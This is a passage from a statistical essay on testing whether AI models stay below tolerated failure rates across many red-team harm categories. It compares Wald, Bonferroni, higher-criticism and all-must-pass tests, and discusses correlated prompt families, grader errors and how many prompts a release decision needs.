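Errors in these estimates don't cancel out, because the statistic uses the inverse of the matrix. Suppose one variance estimate is half the true value and another is one and a half times the true value, so the errors average to zero. The first category's squared distance then counts double and the second's counts two thirds, for an average weight of 1.33. Errors that average to zero therefore tend to make W too large. Correlated categories make this worse, because W also weights combinations of categories, such as hate minus privacy. With more combinations,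 it is more likely that one happens to vary very little in the sample and so gets a very large weight.

For normally distributed data there is a formula for the average inflation. If n observations each provide a result in all K categories, the estimated inverse is too large by a factor of

(n − 1) / (n − K − 2).

The inflation is 1.3% with 12 categories and 1,000 observations, and 57% with 35 categories and 100 observations. The number of categories therefore matters mainly relative to the number of observations.

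The chi-squared cut-off does not correct for this. It is derived by letting the number of observations grow while K stays fixed, which makes the covariance matrix effectively known. An evaluator with limited data is therefore comparing an inflated statistic with a cut-off that assumes no inflation.

### Evidence from economics

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from economists, who often test many restrictions at once. For example, they may check that the treatment and control groups in a randomised trial were similar at the start by fitting a regression that predicts treatment from all the background variables, then testing jointly whether every coefficient is zero. In *Striking the Right Balance*, Kerwin, Rostom and Sterck (2024) simulated trials with 500 people, 50 unrelated background variables and randomly assigned treatment. At a stated level of 10%, the joint test found an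 imbalance about 50% of the time. This rate was close to 10% only with about 5,000 people or with fewer than 10 variables.

That failure comes from one way of estimating the variance. Most economists use "robust" standard errors, which let the amount of noise differ from person to person and estimate it from each person's residual, the gap between the observed and predicted values. A regression with many variables fits the most unusual people too closely, so their residuals are too small and the test underestimates the noise. A World Bank blog post on these results gives the same explanation and suggests testing 10 to 20 variables instead of 30 to 50. When Kerwin and colleagues assumed equal noise for everyone, the joint test kept its stated error rate even with 50 variables, as long as the treatment was assigned person by person. A joint test can therefore be accurate if it avoids estimating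 too many variances from too little data.

*Joint diagnostic test of regression discontinuity designs* (Fusejima, Ishihara and Sawada, 2023) compares joint tests with Bonferroni on the same data. A regression discontinuity study compares people just above and just below a threshold, such as the exam mark needed for a scholarship. Researchers check that nothing else jumps at the threshold, usually by testing each background variable separately. In 60 such studies from leading economics journals, the median number of tests was 12. Individual tests rejected 4.6% of the time, about as often as expected if nothing was wrong, but 35% of the studies had at least one rejection.

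Fusejima and colleagues then simulated 3,000 datasets for each setting, with no jump in any variable. The table shows how often each method falsely rejected the joint null at a stated error rate of 5%, with 500 observations and uncorrelated variables. Every method also tests for a jump in the number of people at the threshold, so 25 variables make 26 hypotheses.

| Background variables | Wald | Bonferroni | Maximum test | Standardized Wald |
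|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 8.6% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 89.6% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 3.4% |

The maximum test uses the largest single deviation. The standardized Wald test divides each deviation by its standard error and sums the squares, without inverting the covariance matrix. Both account for correlation by simulating the cut-off from correlated normal variables. The standardized Wald test works far better than the ordinary one, which suggests that inverting the matrix is the main cause of the ordinary test's problems.

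The ordinary Wald test improved with more data, but it still rejected 52% of the time with 1,000 observations and 25 variables, compared with 7.4% for Bonferroni. The estimates rely mostly on people close to the threshold, so the effective samples were much smaller than 500 or 1,000. When the variables had a correlation of 0.9, Bonferroni's rejection rate with 500 observations and 25 variables fell to 2.4%, while the Wald test's was still 82%.

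The maximum test had more power than Bonferroni in every setting that Fusejima and colleagues compared, especially when the variables were strongly correlated. The standardized Wald test did best when many moderately correlated variables each jumped a little, but it could do worse than the other two tests when only one variable jumped.

### Repairing the Wald test

An evaluator can keep the Wald statistic and find a better cut-off. Kerwin and colleagues randomly reassign the treatment 500 times and recalculate the statistic each time. Because the reassigned treatment has no real relation to anyone's background, the recalculated values show how large the statistic gets by chance. This method brought the false-positive rate to the stated 10% in all their simulations. It also changed the verdict on two published trials, raising the p-value for one comparison from 0.088 to 0.278 and for another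 from 0.068 to 0.186.

A developer who compares a new model with an old one on the same prompts can use the same idea. If the models are equally safe on every prompt, swapping their labels at random doesn't change the distribution of the results. The developer can swap labels thousands of times and see how often chance alone produces a statistic as large as the one observed. This method can't test a model against a fixed tolerance of 1%, because there is no second model to swap labels with.

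Another common repair is the bootstrap, in which the researcher generates artificial datasets from a fitted model and takes the test's cut-off from their statistics, but this can overcorrect. Hill (2022), in *Testing (Infinitely) Many Zero Restrictions*, tested whether a group of regression coefficients were all zero. The ordinary Wald test was "severely over-sized", meaning it falsely rejected too often. With 100 observations and 35 coefficients, the bootstrapped version falsely rejected only 0.1% of the time at a stated 5%, because its cut-off was much too high. With 1,000 observations the rate was 3.4%. A bootstrapped maximum test, which estimates each coefficient in its own small regression, falsely rejected 5.1% of the time with 100 observations. But when the model contained 10 further coefficients that were not being tested, a version scaled by standard errors falsely rejected up to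 10.7% of the time.

A test that almost never rejects a true null will usually miss false ones too. In Hill's simulation with 100 observations and 35 coefficients, one of them slightly above zero, the bootstrapped Wald test detected the difference 3.3% of the time and the maximum test 76%. *Testing Many Zero Restrictions in a High Dimensional Linear Regression Setting* (Hill, 2023) reports 11% for the Wald test and 98% for the maximum test in a similar comparison. These detection rates don't fit the designs as described. With the stated coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0015, the true effect is about 0.04 or 0.05 standard errors, and a test that keeps a 5% level could detect an effect that small at most slightly more than 5% of the time. The false rejection rates don't depend on these coefficients, so they are better evidence than the detection rates.

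Anatolyev and Sølvsten (2021), in *Testing Many Restrictions Under Heteroskedasticity*, correct the cut-off with a formula. They start from the F statistic, which uses one pooled estimate of the noise and so avoids inverting a large robust covariance matrix. They then work out the statistic's average and spread under the null. To estimate the noise in one observation, they fit the regression without it, so that it can't pull the prediction towards itself. The spread depends on products of these noise levels, which they estimate by leaving out three observations at a time.

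In the paper's simulations, the corrected test rejected a true null at almost exactly the stated rate with as few as 100 observations, while conventional Wald and F tests rejected it almost every time in some settings. The corrected test had up to about 15 percentage points less power than an exact F test in cases where the exact test was also valid.

### Why rare failures matter more in red-teaming

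Red-teaming avoids much of this trouble. When each category has its own prompts, all 66 covariances among the 12 categories are zero, so the evaluator has no large matrix to invert. The 12 variances don't need separate estimates either. Each response is either safe or unsafe, so a category with failure rate r has a variance of r(1 − r)/1,000, and the null hypothesis specifies r.

The test must again account for covariances between categories if the same prompts are used for every category, for example when a grader checks each response for all 12 harms. With 1,000 such prompts, the formula for normal data implies an actual size of about 5.5% for 12 categories and 21% for 100. Estimating the covariance matrix therefore distorts the error rate only slightly with 12 categories but too much with 100.

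Rare failures cause trouble much sooner. The textbook Wald statistic, which takes each variance from the observed failure rate, is undefined if any category has no unsafe responses, because the estimated variance is then zero. This happens most often to the safest models. If the true failure rate is 0.1% in every category, a given category has a 37% chance of no unsafe responses in 1,000, and the chance that at least one of 12 has none is

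1 − (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰)¹² = 99.6%.

A common fix is to add a small number to the count of unsafe responses, but the result then depends on the number chosen. For a category with no unsafe responses, adding 0.5 makes its contribution to W about 180, and adding 1 makes it about 81. Either contribution alone is far above 21.0, the cut-off for all 12 categories together.

Low counts distort the statistic even when they are not zero. If a category whose true rate is at the tolerance has only 3 unsafe responses, the variance estimated from the observed rate is small, and the category contributes 16.4 to W. If it has 2, it contributes 32. The chance that at least one of 12 such categories has 3 or fewer unsafe responses is 11%, and nearly all of these cases end in rejection.

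Calculating the variance at the tolerance instead of at the observed rate, as the earlier examples of W did, fixes this. Statisticians call this a score test. An empty category then adds a reasonable 10.1 to W. The table compares the actual false-alarm rates of several tests whose stated rate is 5%. Every category is exactly at the 1% tolerance and has 1,000 separate prompts. The joint figures for 12 and 100 categories are approximate.

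| Test | 1 category | 12 categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, variance from the observed rate | 7.3% | 19% | 50% |
| Wald, variance at the tolerance | 3.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Signed Wald, variance at the tolerance | 4.8% | 8% | 13% |
| Bonferroni, normal approximation | 4.8% | 8.0% | 13.9% |
| Bonferroni, exact binomial | 4.8% | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The score version of the ordinary Wald test has an error rate close to the stated level, but it can't distinguish a very safe model from a dangerous one. The signed version can, though its error rate is less accurate because it uses only excesses above the tolerance, and counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution.

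A simulated cut-off also corrects the signed version. The evaluator draws 12 binomial counts at a true failure rate of 1%, calculates the signed statistic, and repeats this many thousands of times. The new cut-off is the value that only 5% of the results exceed, which is about 15 instead of 13.4. It keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every safe model, because a lower failure rate in any category makes a large statistic less likely. The model with 14 unsafe responses in every category has a statistic of 19.4, so the evaluator still rejects it.

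### Bonferroni and the far tail

The table also shows that Bonferroni can exceed its level. The union inequality behind it always holds, but the correction guarantees the error rate only if each p-value is valid. As the number of categories grows, the corrected level α/K moves further into the tail of the distribution, where approximations are least reliable. An error of 0.3 percentage points is small for a test at 5%, but it raises the error rate of a test at 0.42% by about 70%.

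Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To How Many Simultaneous Hypothesis Tests Can Normal, Student's t or Bootstrap*, work out how many tests can be run together before approximate p-values become too inaccurate. They had genetics in mind, where a researcher may test 10,000 genes with only a few dozen samples. With N tests on n observations each, the errors in the p-values have to be much smaller than 1/N. For t-tests with p-values from the normal or Student's t distribution, the overall error rate approaches its stated value if the logarithm of N grows more slowly than the cube root of n. With bootstrap p-values, the logarithm of N can grow almost as fast as the square root of n.

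The theorem describes what happens as the samples grow, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy in a finite sample, even when its condition seems to leave plenty of room (the logarithm of 12 is about 2.5, and the cube root of 1,000 is 10). The error in a finite sample depends on skewness, a measure of how lopsided the data are, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution. A single response with a 1% chance of being unsafe has a skewness of 9.8, and one with a 0.1% chance has a skewness of 31.6. Fan and colleagues also study two-sided tests, where too few rejections in one tail partly make up for too many in the other. A release test looks at only one tail, so its errors can't offset each other in this way.

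In the running example, the normal approximation puts the Bonferroni cut-off 2.64 standard errors above 10, at 18.3 unsafe responses, so the evaluator flags a category at 19. The exact probability of 19 or more is 0.69%, above the permitted 0.42%, and the overall false-alarm rate is 8%. Fusejima and colleagues likewise attribute the excess rejections by Bonferroni and the maximum test in their simulations to inaccuracy in the tail. They found that accuracy there improved with 3,000 observations.

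The error is much larger when the evaluator tries to show that the model is safe and calculates the standard error from the observed rate. A low count then makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With the Bonferroni correction for 12 categories, the normal approximation clears a category at 4 or fewer unsafe responses, although the exact limit is 2. If every category is at the tolerance, the chance of at least one false clearance is 29% instead of 5%. The same approximation makes the all-must-pass test pass categories with 5 unsafe responses, which raises its highest false-pass rate to 6.6%. In the worst case, a developer tests only 100 prompts and sees no unsafe responses. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the model seems to be infinitely many standard errors below the tolerance, although 100 safe responses are too few to clear any category.

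Exact binomial tests use no approximation, so they remove all of these errors at any number of categories. They are somewhat conservative. With 100 categories, the exact Bonferroni test has a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, about half the rate the evaluator was willing to accept. The bootstrap can't replace exact tests here, because if all 1,000 responses were safe, every resample contains only safe responses and the estimated uncertainty is zero.

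### When 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 observations

An exact binomial test is guaranteed to keep its stated error rate only if the responses are independent. Red-team prompts often come in related groups, such as rewordings of one seed prompt or repeated runs of the same prompt. A model that fails on one prompt in a group is more likely to fail on the others, so the number of unsafe responses varies more than it would under a binomial distribution.

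The table applies the usual cut-offs to 1,000 responses that fall into families of different sizes. It assumes that the model treats all members of a family alike. In the first two rows every category is at the 1% tolerance. In the last row one category is at the tolerance and the other 11 never fail.

| | 1,000 separate prompts | 500 pairs | 100 families of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flag in one category (16 or more) | 4.8% | 13% | 26% |
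| Any false flag with Bonferroni (20 or more) | 3.9% | 32% | 97% |
| False pass under the all-must-pass test (4 or fewer in each category) | 2.9% | 12% | 37% |

Even families of two seriously distort the tests' error rates. With families of ten, the Bonferroni correction makes no difference to a single category's result, because the count jumps from 10 to 20 and every cut-off in between gives the same result. Joint tests have the same problem because they add up the same unreliable counts.

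Real families are usually less uniform. If each family has m members and the results of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of the failure rate is larger than the binomial formula implies by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten members and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 357 independent ones. For repeated runs of the same prompt, the correlation depends on why the model fails. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of an unsafe response on each run, the runs are independent, and each adds as much information as a new prompt would. If one prompt in 100 always produces an unsafe response and the others never do, repeating a prompt adds no information.

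An evaluator can estimate how much dependence among prompts inflates the variance by resampling whole prompt families, keeping every variant and run, much as the maxT procedure resamples jailbreak templates. The estimate is the variance of the failure rate across several thousand resamples divided by the binomial variance. As a check, the evaluator can make the release decision twice, once treating the prompts as independent and once using the variance from whole families. If the decisions differ, the analysis that assumed independence understated the uncertainty.

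Resampling has limits when there are few families. Kerwin and colleagues also simulated trials that assigned treatment to 100 groups of five people instead of to individuals. All conventional joint tests then rejected too often, including those with standard errors designed for grouped data, and the problem persisted in large datasets with relatively few variables. Adding more groups helps, but adding more people to each group is a poor substitute. Resampling also fails in a category with no unsafe responses, for the same reason the ordinary bootstrap does.

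If the families are independent and of equal size, a certification rule can use a simple exact test instead. The evaluator counts a family as failed if any of its responses is unsafe, then applies the binomial test to families. On average, the share of unsafe responses can't exceed the share of failed families, so showing that fewer than 1% of families fail also shows that the failure rate is below 1%. With 500 pairs, the category passes if at most one pair fails, and the false-pass rate is at most 4.0%. With 100 families, the category can't pass, because a pass requires at least 299. For a detection rule, counting failed families would overstate the failure rate. The evaluator can instead test one randomly chosen response from each family, though this ignores the other responses.

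Resampling prompts cannot correct the errors of a shared grader. Suppose the grader misses three unsafe responses in ten. A category with a true failure rate of 1% then appears to have a rate of 0.7%, and it passes the all-must-pass test 17% of the time instead of 2.9%. Every resample contains the same mistakes, so the estimate looks as precise as before. The evaluator needs people to check a large random sample of the responses that the grader marked safe, because only about 3 in 1,000 of them are unsafe in this example.

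## Finding one bad category or many slightly bad ones

Under a detection rule, even when both tests keep their stated error rates, Bonferroni is better at finding one very bad category, and a joint test is better at finding a small excess in every category. The choice therefore depends on how an unsafe model's harm is spread across the categories. Under a certification rule, every category has to pass, so the spread doesn't affect the choice.

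### Four cases

The table compares the tests at the 5% level, assuming independent, normally distributed estimates with known variances. A category's excess is its true failure rate minus the tolerance, in standard errors. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% tolerance, an excess of 4 means a true failure rate of about 2.3%, and an excess of 1 means about 1.3%. When only one category is unsafe, the others are exactly at the tolerance.

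| Chance of detecting the unsafe model | Bonferroni | Wald |
|---|---|---|
| One category 4 above, 12 categories | 91% | 76% |
| One category 4 above, 100 categories | 76% | 29% |
| Every category 1 above, 12 categories | 46% | 60% |
| Every category 1 above, 100 categories | 67% | over 99.9% |

This Bonferroni test is one-sided, so it detects only high failure rates, while the Wald test also detects low ones. That gives Bonferroni an advantage, but it doesn't explain which test wins for each model. A two-sided Bonferroni test would detect the four models 87%, 70%, 32% and 48% of the time, so the same test would still win in each row. The signed Wald test, which is also one-sided, would detect the two models with 12 categories about 85% and 88% of the time.

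Safe categories add noise to the joint Wald statistic, W, which makes a single bad category harder to detect as the number of categories, K, grows. When all K categories are at the tolerance, W has a mean of K and a standard deviation of √(2K), which is 4.9 for 12 categories and 14.1 for 100. A single category 4 standard errors above the tolerance adds 16 to W on average. That is 3.3 standard deviations of the noise with 12 categories but only 1.1 with 100. The Bonferroni correction tests each category separately, and its threshold rises only from 2.64 to 3.29 standard errors between 12 and 100 categories.

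When every category is slightly unsafe, each one adds to both the signal and the noise. W increases on average by 12 (2.4 standard deviations) with 12 categories and by 100 (7.1 standard deviations) with 100. Bonferroni gains much less from the extra categories because it detects a problem only when at least one category stands out.

*Power Enhancement in High Dimensional Cross-Sectional Tests* (Fan, Liao and Yao, 2013) gives the same explanation for the Wald test's weakness in finance, where a pricing theory may fail for only a few of several hundred shares. Estimation errors add up across all the shares, so the test needs a cut-off so high that it can miss the few real failures.

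The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic for real counts of unsafe responses. Counts vary more at a failure rate of 2.3% than at 1%, and the exact Bonferroni cut-off of 20 is stricter than the normal approximation implies. In the running example, Bonferroni would therefore flag the single bad category about 74% of the time instead of 91%.

### Sparse and dense harm

Statisticians call an alternative to the null sparse if only a few of the hypotheses are false and dense if many are. *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) derives the boundary between sparse and dense and the best test on each side. The paper is about regression coefficients, but its simplest case is a set of independent normal estimates, like the category estimates here.

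They write the number of false hypotheses as a power of the total, so here K^(1−β) of the K categories are unsafe. The parameter β measures sparsity, from 0, where every category is unsafe, to 1, where only one is. The table converts their ranges of β into numbers of unsafe categories.

| Sparsity exponent β | Unsafe among 12 | Unsafe among 100 | Unsafe among 10,000 | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
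| 0 to ½ (dense) | 4 or more | 10 or more | 100 or more | Sum of squares |
| ½ to ¾ (moderately sparse) | 2 or 3 | 4 to 9 | 11 to 99 | Higher criticism |
| ¾ to 1 (very sparse) | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 10 | Largest statistic or higher criticism |

When the categories are independent, the Wald statistic is the sum of the squared category statistics. Comparing the largest category statistic with a cut-off is the same as using Bonferroni. With K categories, unsafe categories are dense if there are more than √K of them, moderately sparse if there are between the fourth root of K and √K, and very sparse if there are fewer than the fourth root of K.

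The "best" test is the one that can detect the smallest excess as K grows without limit. In the dense range, the sum of squares becomes certain to detect the harm if the number of unsafe categories times the squared excess grows faster than √K. If that product grows more slowly than √K, no test does better than random guessing. In the dense range, each excess can therefore be far below one standard error and still be detectable if enough categories share it.

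If only one category is unsafe, the same condition means that the sum of squares can detect it only when its excess is larger than about K^(1/4), while the largest statistic requires an excess of only about √(2 log K). The difference also matters for realistic numbers of categories. For an 80% chance of detection, a lone bad category must be 3.5 standard errors above the tolerance with Bonferroni and 4.2 with the Wald test when there are 12 categories, 4.1 and 6.4 when there are 100, and 4.7 and 10.8 when there are 1,000.

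The theory is for very large K, but the crossover also appears with 12 categories. Suppose the squared excesses, measured in standard errors, add up to 12. The Wald test then has 60% power however the harm is spread. Bonferroni has 80% power if one category has all the harm, 60% if three categories each have an excess of 2 standard errors, and 46% if all 12 each have an excess of 1. The tests have equal power at three unsafe categories, which is close to √12 ≈ 3.5.

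### Higher criticism

In the moderately sparse range, the unsafe categories are too few to raise the sum much and too weak to stand out individually. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 categories are unsafe, each exceeding the tolerance by 1.5 standard errors. The highest result among the 40 will typically be about 3.6 standard errors above the tolerance, but the highest among the 9,960 safe categories will be about 3.8. An evaluator who looks only at the largest result is therefore more likely to pick a safe category than an unsafe one.

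The evidence lies in the number of fairly high results. Higher criticism, an idea of the statistician John Tukey, measures whether there are too many of them. For a cut-off t, let N(t) be the number of categories with a p-value at or below t. If all the categories are at the tolerance, N(t) averages Kt, so the evaluator calculates

HC = the largest value of (N(t) − Kt) / √(Kt(1 − t)) over all cut-offs t.

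The higher criticism statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the count of low p-values exceeds its expected value, at whichever cut-off makes that excess largest. To use it, the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance how many categories are unsafe or how bad they are.

For example, suppose a developer tests 100 categories and six of them have 19 unsafe responses in 1,000. Bonferroni flags nothing, because its cut-off with 100 categories is 23. The p-value for 19 is 0.69%, so the evaluator would expect 0.69 categories to do that badly by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Six is 6.4 standard deviations above the expected number. If all the categories were safe, HC would reach 6.4 at most about 3% of the time, so the evaluator rejects the all-safe null. (The chance is that high because a single very small p-value can also produce a large HC, which is why the evaluator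 should find the cut-off by simulation.)

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that when β is above ½, higher criticism detects harm down to the limit of what any test can detect. Bonferroni reaches that limit only when β is at least ¾. With 40 unsafe categories in 10,000, their formulas give a limit of 1.35 standard errors of excess harm for any test and 1.58 for Bonferroni. In their simulations with 10,000 and 100,000 variables, the sum of squares did better as more variables had effects, the largest statistic did worse, and higher criticism stayed competitive throughout.

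These results assume normal data, but *Unification of Rare/Weak Detection Models* (Kipnis, 2021) extends them to a wide class of tests by working directly with p-values. The class includes tests on counts, such as exact binomial tests, whose p-values are often slightly too large under the null. Higher criticism again reaches the detection limit. Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, asymptotically has no power when β is above ½. A test that compares each ordered p-value with its rank, such as Simes' test, gets no closer to the detection limit than Bonferroni does.

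With 12 categories, higher criticism offers little advantage over Bonferroni or the Wald test. It should beat both only when two or three categories are unsafe, and both already have reasonable power then.

### How failures spread in practice

Both patterns appear in published results. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies, scores 14 models in 43 categories. A model gets 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance with a harmful request.

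Claude Haiku 4.5's low scores are concentrated in a few categories. It scored 0.89 overall and had a perfect score in 23 categories, but scored only 0.21 on automated decision-making and 0.42 on advice in heavily regulated industries. Its only other score below 0.70 was 0.50 on erotic content. Mistral Large scored low in nearly every category, with 0.17 overall and at most 0.34 in 41 of the 43 categories.

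With enough prompts, neither model would pass any of the tests at a 1% tolerance, so neither is a hard case. Whether a pattern counts as sparse also depends on the tolerance. Haiku has three weak categories if the limit is a score of 0.70, but 20 if it is a perfect score.

Changes between models can also be concentrated in one category. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares two open-weight models with the company's earlier o4-mini. Both open-weight models tended to do significantly better on OpenAI's harder set of harmful conversations, but the smaller one did worse on illicit and violent requests. The slight decline on hate in GPT-6 Astra's image tests was similarly isolated.

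A broad regression is harder to find in published summaries, because an overall rate can rise through a small increase in every category or a large increase in one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Mythos 5.1 responded undesirably to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", which would fit either pattern.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) provides better evidence on which pattern is more common. Contreras tested 20 commercial models with 25 prompts in each of ten categories, then removed 24 prompts that his automated grader had scored inconsistently. The best model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gave safe responses 86.2% of the time overall but only 45.5% of the time on privacy and impersonation. No model did better in that category, where the average was 24.3%, compared with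 95.7% on misinformation.

Contreras tested for differences between models and between categories using analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. His published statistics imply that differences between categories account for about 64% of the variation in the 200 scores, and differences between models for about 15%. The remaining 21% combines sampling error with weaknesses specific to one model in one category. Much of the unevenness is therefore shared, with most models failing in the same categories.

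Joint and separate tests also gave different results when Contreras compared models on real safety data. The joint test showed a difference somewhere among the 20 models (p = 0.04), but no pair differed significantly after he corrected for all 190 pairwise comparisons. His joint test was weaker than it had to be because it treated the large differences between categories as noise. Comparing the models within each category would raise its F statistic from 1.68 to about 6.4.

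This evidence favours Bonferroni as the main detection test, since even good models tend to have a few bad categories. Because models share weaknesses, the evaluator can also divide the 5% unequally before testing, giving larger shares to categories in which earlier models did badly, such as privacy. But the evidence comes from models with failure rates far above 1%, and models close to the tolerance may fail differently. For example, a change that weakens refusals in general could raise the failure rate slightly in every category, and Bonferroni would often miss it.

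### Running both tests

An evaluator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run both tests at 2.5% each and refuse the model if either rejects. By the union inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however the two tests are related. In the four cases above, the pair would detect the unsafe model at least 87%, 70%, 49% and 99.9% of the time. Each figure is higher than that of the weaker single test, though the third only slightly.

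For a release decision, the joint test in the pair should be the signed Wald test, because the ordinary one can lead to rejecting a model for being too safe. Using the signed test also raises the 49% to about 80%.

*Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that splitting the level in this way loses little. As the number of hypotheses grows, the sum of squares and the largest square become independent under the null, even if the individual estimates are moderately correlated. Each test can then run at 1 − √0.95 = 2.53%, barely more than 2.5%. In simulations with 200 to 600 correlated variables and 100 or 200 observations, the combined test falsely rejected between 3.9% and 6.9% of the time at a stated level of 5%. With only 12 categories, the two statistics are clearly related because the largest square is a big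 part of the sum, so the evaluator should keep to 2.5%.

Taking the better of two results wastes some information when both tests give moderate evidence of harm. If each gives a p-value of 4%, neither is below the 2.5% threshold and the evaluator releases the model. The Cauchy combination method averages the two p-values after a transformation that gives small ones great weight. Here the combined p-value is 4%, which is below 5%, so the evaluator refuses the model. *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025) uses this method to combine a largest-value test with a sum test, citing earlier work that found it more powerful than using the smaller p-value. But the Cauchy method's error rate is only approximate when the tests are dependent, while splitting the 5% equally between the two tests has an exact guarantee.

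Fan, Liao and Yao add a second term to the Wald statistic instead of running a second test. The term includes only estimates so far from the null that chance would rarely produce even one. It is therefore almost always zero when the null is true, so the evaluator can keep the Wald test's usual cut-off. When the term isn't zero, it is usually large enough by itself to reject the null, and the estimates included in it show which categories are responsible.

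The weakness of this approach, as Feng and colleagues point out, is that the extra term contributes nothing unless the excess is very large. With 1,000 prompts in each of 100 categories, the threshold they quote is about 4.15 standard errors. A category with a true excess of 4 standard errors would pass it only 44% of the time, while Bonferroni would flag it 76% of the time.

Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest combining the sum of squares with higher criticism instead of with Bonferroni, again by splitting the significance level, so that the test works whether few or many categories are unsafe. This could help a developer who tests hundreds of narrow risks. *AIR-BENCH Live* divides its categories into 335 such risks, and higher criticism should have the advantage when between 5 and 18 of them are unsafe. But the benchmark collects only eight responses per risk from each model. If the tolerated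 rate of unsafe responses is 1%, one unsafe response in eight has a p-value of 7.7%. A developer would need many more prompts per risk before the choice between these tests mattered much.

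## How often a good model fails when every category must pass

The all-must-pass test limits false passes without a correction, but a safe model can fail it through bad luck in any one category. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the tolerance, gives 4 or fewer unsafe responses in a given category 99.6% of the time, so it passes all 12 about 96% of the time. With 100 categories, it passes 69% of the time.

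A Bonferroni correction also makes each test harder to pass. With 12 categories, the model may give at most 2 unsafe responses in each. The model stays within this limit 92% of the time in one category but only 37% of the time in all 12 at once. The table shows how often three safe models pass with 1,000 prompts in each category.

| Failure rate in every category | 1 category | 12 categories | 12, with Bonferroni | 100 categories | 100, with Bonferroni |
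|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 96% | 37% | 69% | almost 0 |
| 0.2% | 95% | 52% | 0.9% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.5% | 44% | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The chance of passing falls as the number of categories in which the model sometimes fails rises. A model with a 0.5% failure rate on hate and no failures elsewhere passes 44% of the time, whether the evaluator tests 12 categories or 100. If it fails at that rate in all 12 categories, it passes about once in 19,000 evaluations.

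Zhang and colleagues show that a good model can still often fail under a less strict rule, which uses no statistical test and releases a model if every estimate is within its limit. If each true rate is one standard error inside its limit, each estimate is within the limit 84% of the time, but all 12 are within their limits only 13% of the time.

### How many prompts a safe model needs

A category can pass with as few as 299 prompts if none produces an unsafe response, however many categories there are. A Bonferroni correction raises this minimum to 546 prompts per category for 12 categories and 757 for 100.

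With only 299 prompts in each of 12 categories, a good model will usually fail. To pass, a model with a 0.1% failure rate has to give 3,588 safe responses in a row, which it does 2.8% of the time. It's better to use more prompts and allow a few failures. With 773 prompts per category, the evaluator can allow 3 unsafe responses in each, and the same model passes 91% of the time.

The next table shows how many prompts per category a model needs to have at least an 80% chance of passing if its failure rate is 0.2% in every category. The Bonferroni figures for 12 and 100 categories are approximate.

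| Categories | All-must-pass | All-must-pass with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 628 | 628 |
| 12 | 1,182 | 1,880 |
| 100 | 1,568 | 3,100 |

Going from one category to 12 nearly doubles the number of prompts needed per category, but going from 12 to 100 adds only about a third. A model with a failure rate closer to the tolerance needs far more prompts. If its failure rate is 0.5% in all 12 categories, it needs about 4,000 prompts in each, without a Bonferroni correction.

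Zhang and colleagues give a general formula for this. For a model to pass all K slices with probability at least 1 − β, it is enough that each slice has

n ≥ W²/(2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

examples. Here W is the width of the range in which a score can fall, and γ is the slice's safety margin, the distance between its true value and the limit.

The margin γ must cover two distances. The first is how far the estimate must clear the limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, a distance of W√(ln(1/α)/2n) keeps the chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe slice at or below α. This distance does not depend on K, because one unsafe slice is enough to stop a release. The second distance allows for a safe slice's estimate looking worse than the truth by chance. The probability that it looks worse by more than W√(ln(K/β)/2n) is at most β/K, so by the union bound, the probability that this happens in any of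 the K slices is at most β. Requiring the two distances to sum to no more than γ gives the formula.

Adding categories therefore lowers the test's power, the chance that a good model passes, but does not raise its error level. A Bonferroni correction would replace α with α/K, which would make each category harder to pass and lower the power further.

The formula is more useful for showing how the required number of prompts changes than for calculating it, because Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative when failures are rare. For the model with a 0.1% failure rate in 12 categories, the formula gives about 87,000 prompts per category, more than 100 times what the exact binomial test needs. The number per category grows slowly with K but quickly as the margin shrinks, quadrupling when the margin is halved. A developer who can run only a limited number of prompts should therefore put more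 of them into the categories where earlier models came closest to the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a safe upgrade that improved every slice by 0.01. The table shows the share of trials in which it passed the all-must-pass test as the amount of data increased.

| Examples per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices | 32 slices with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
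| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

With 2,048 examples, the choice hardly matters for this upgrade. With 512, the correction turns a one-in-four chance of release into none.

Comparing an old and a new model prompt by prompt also reduces the amount of data needed. In an artificial example by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of about 200. The two models' scores in that example mostly rose and fell together, and the gain is smaller when scores are less closely related.

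### Correcting power instead of the error level

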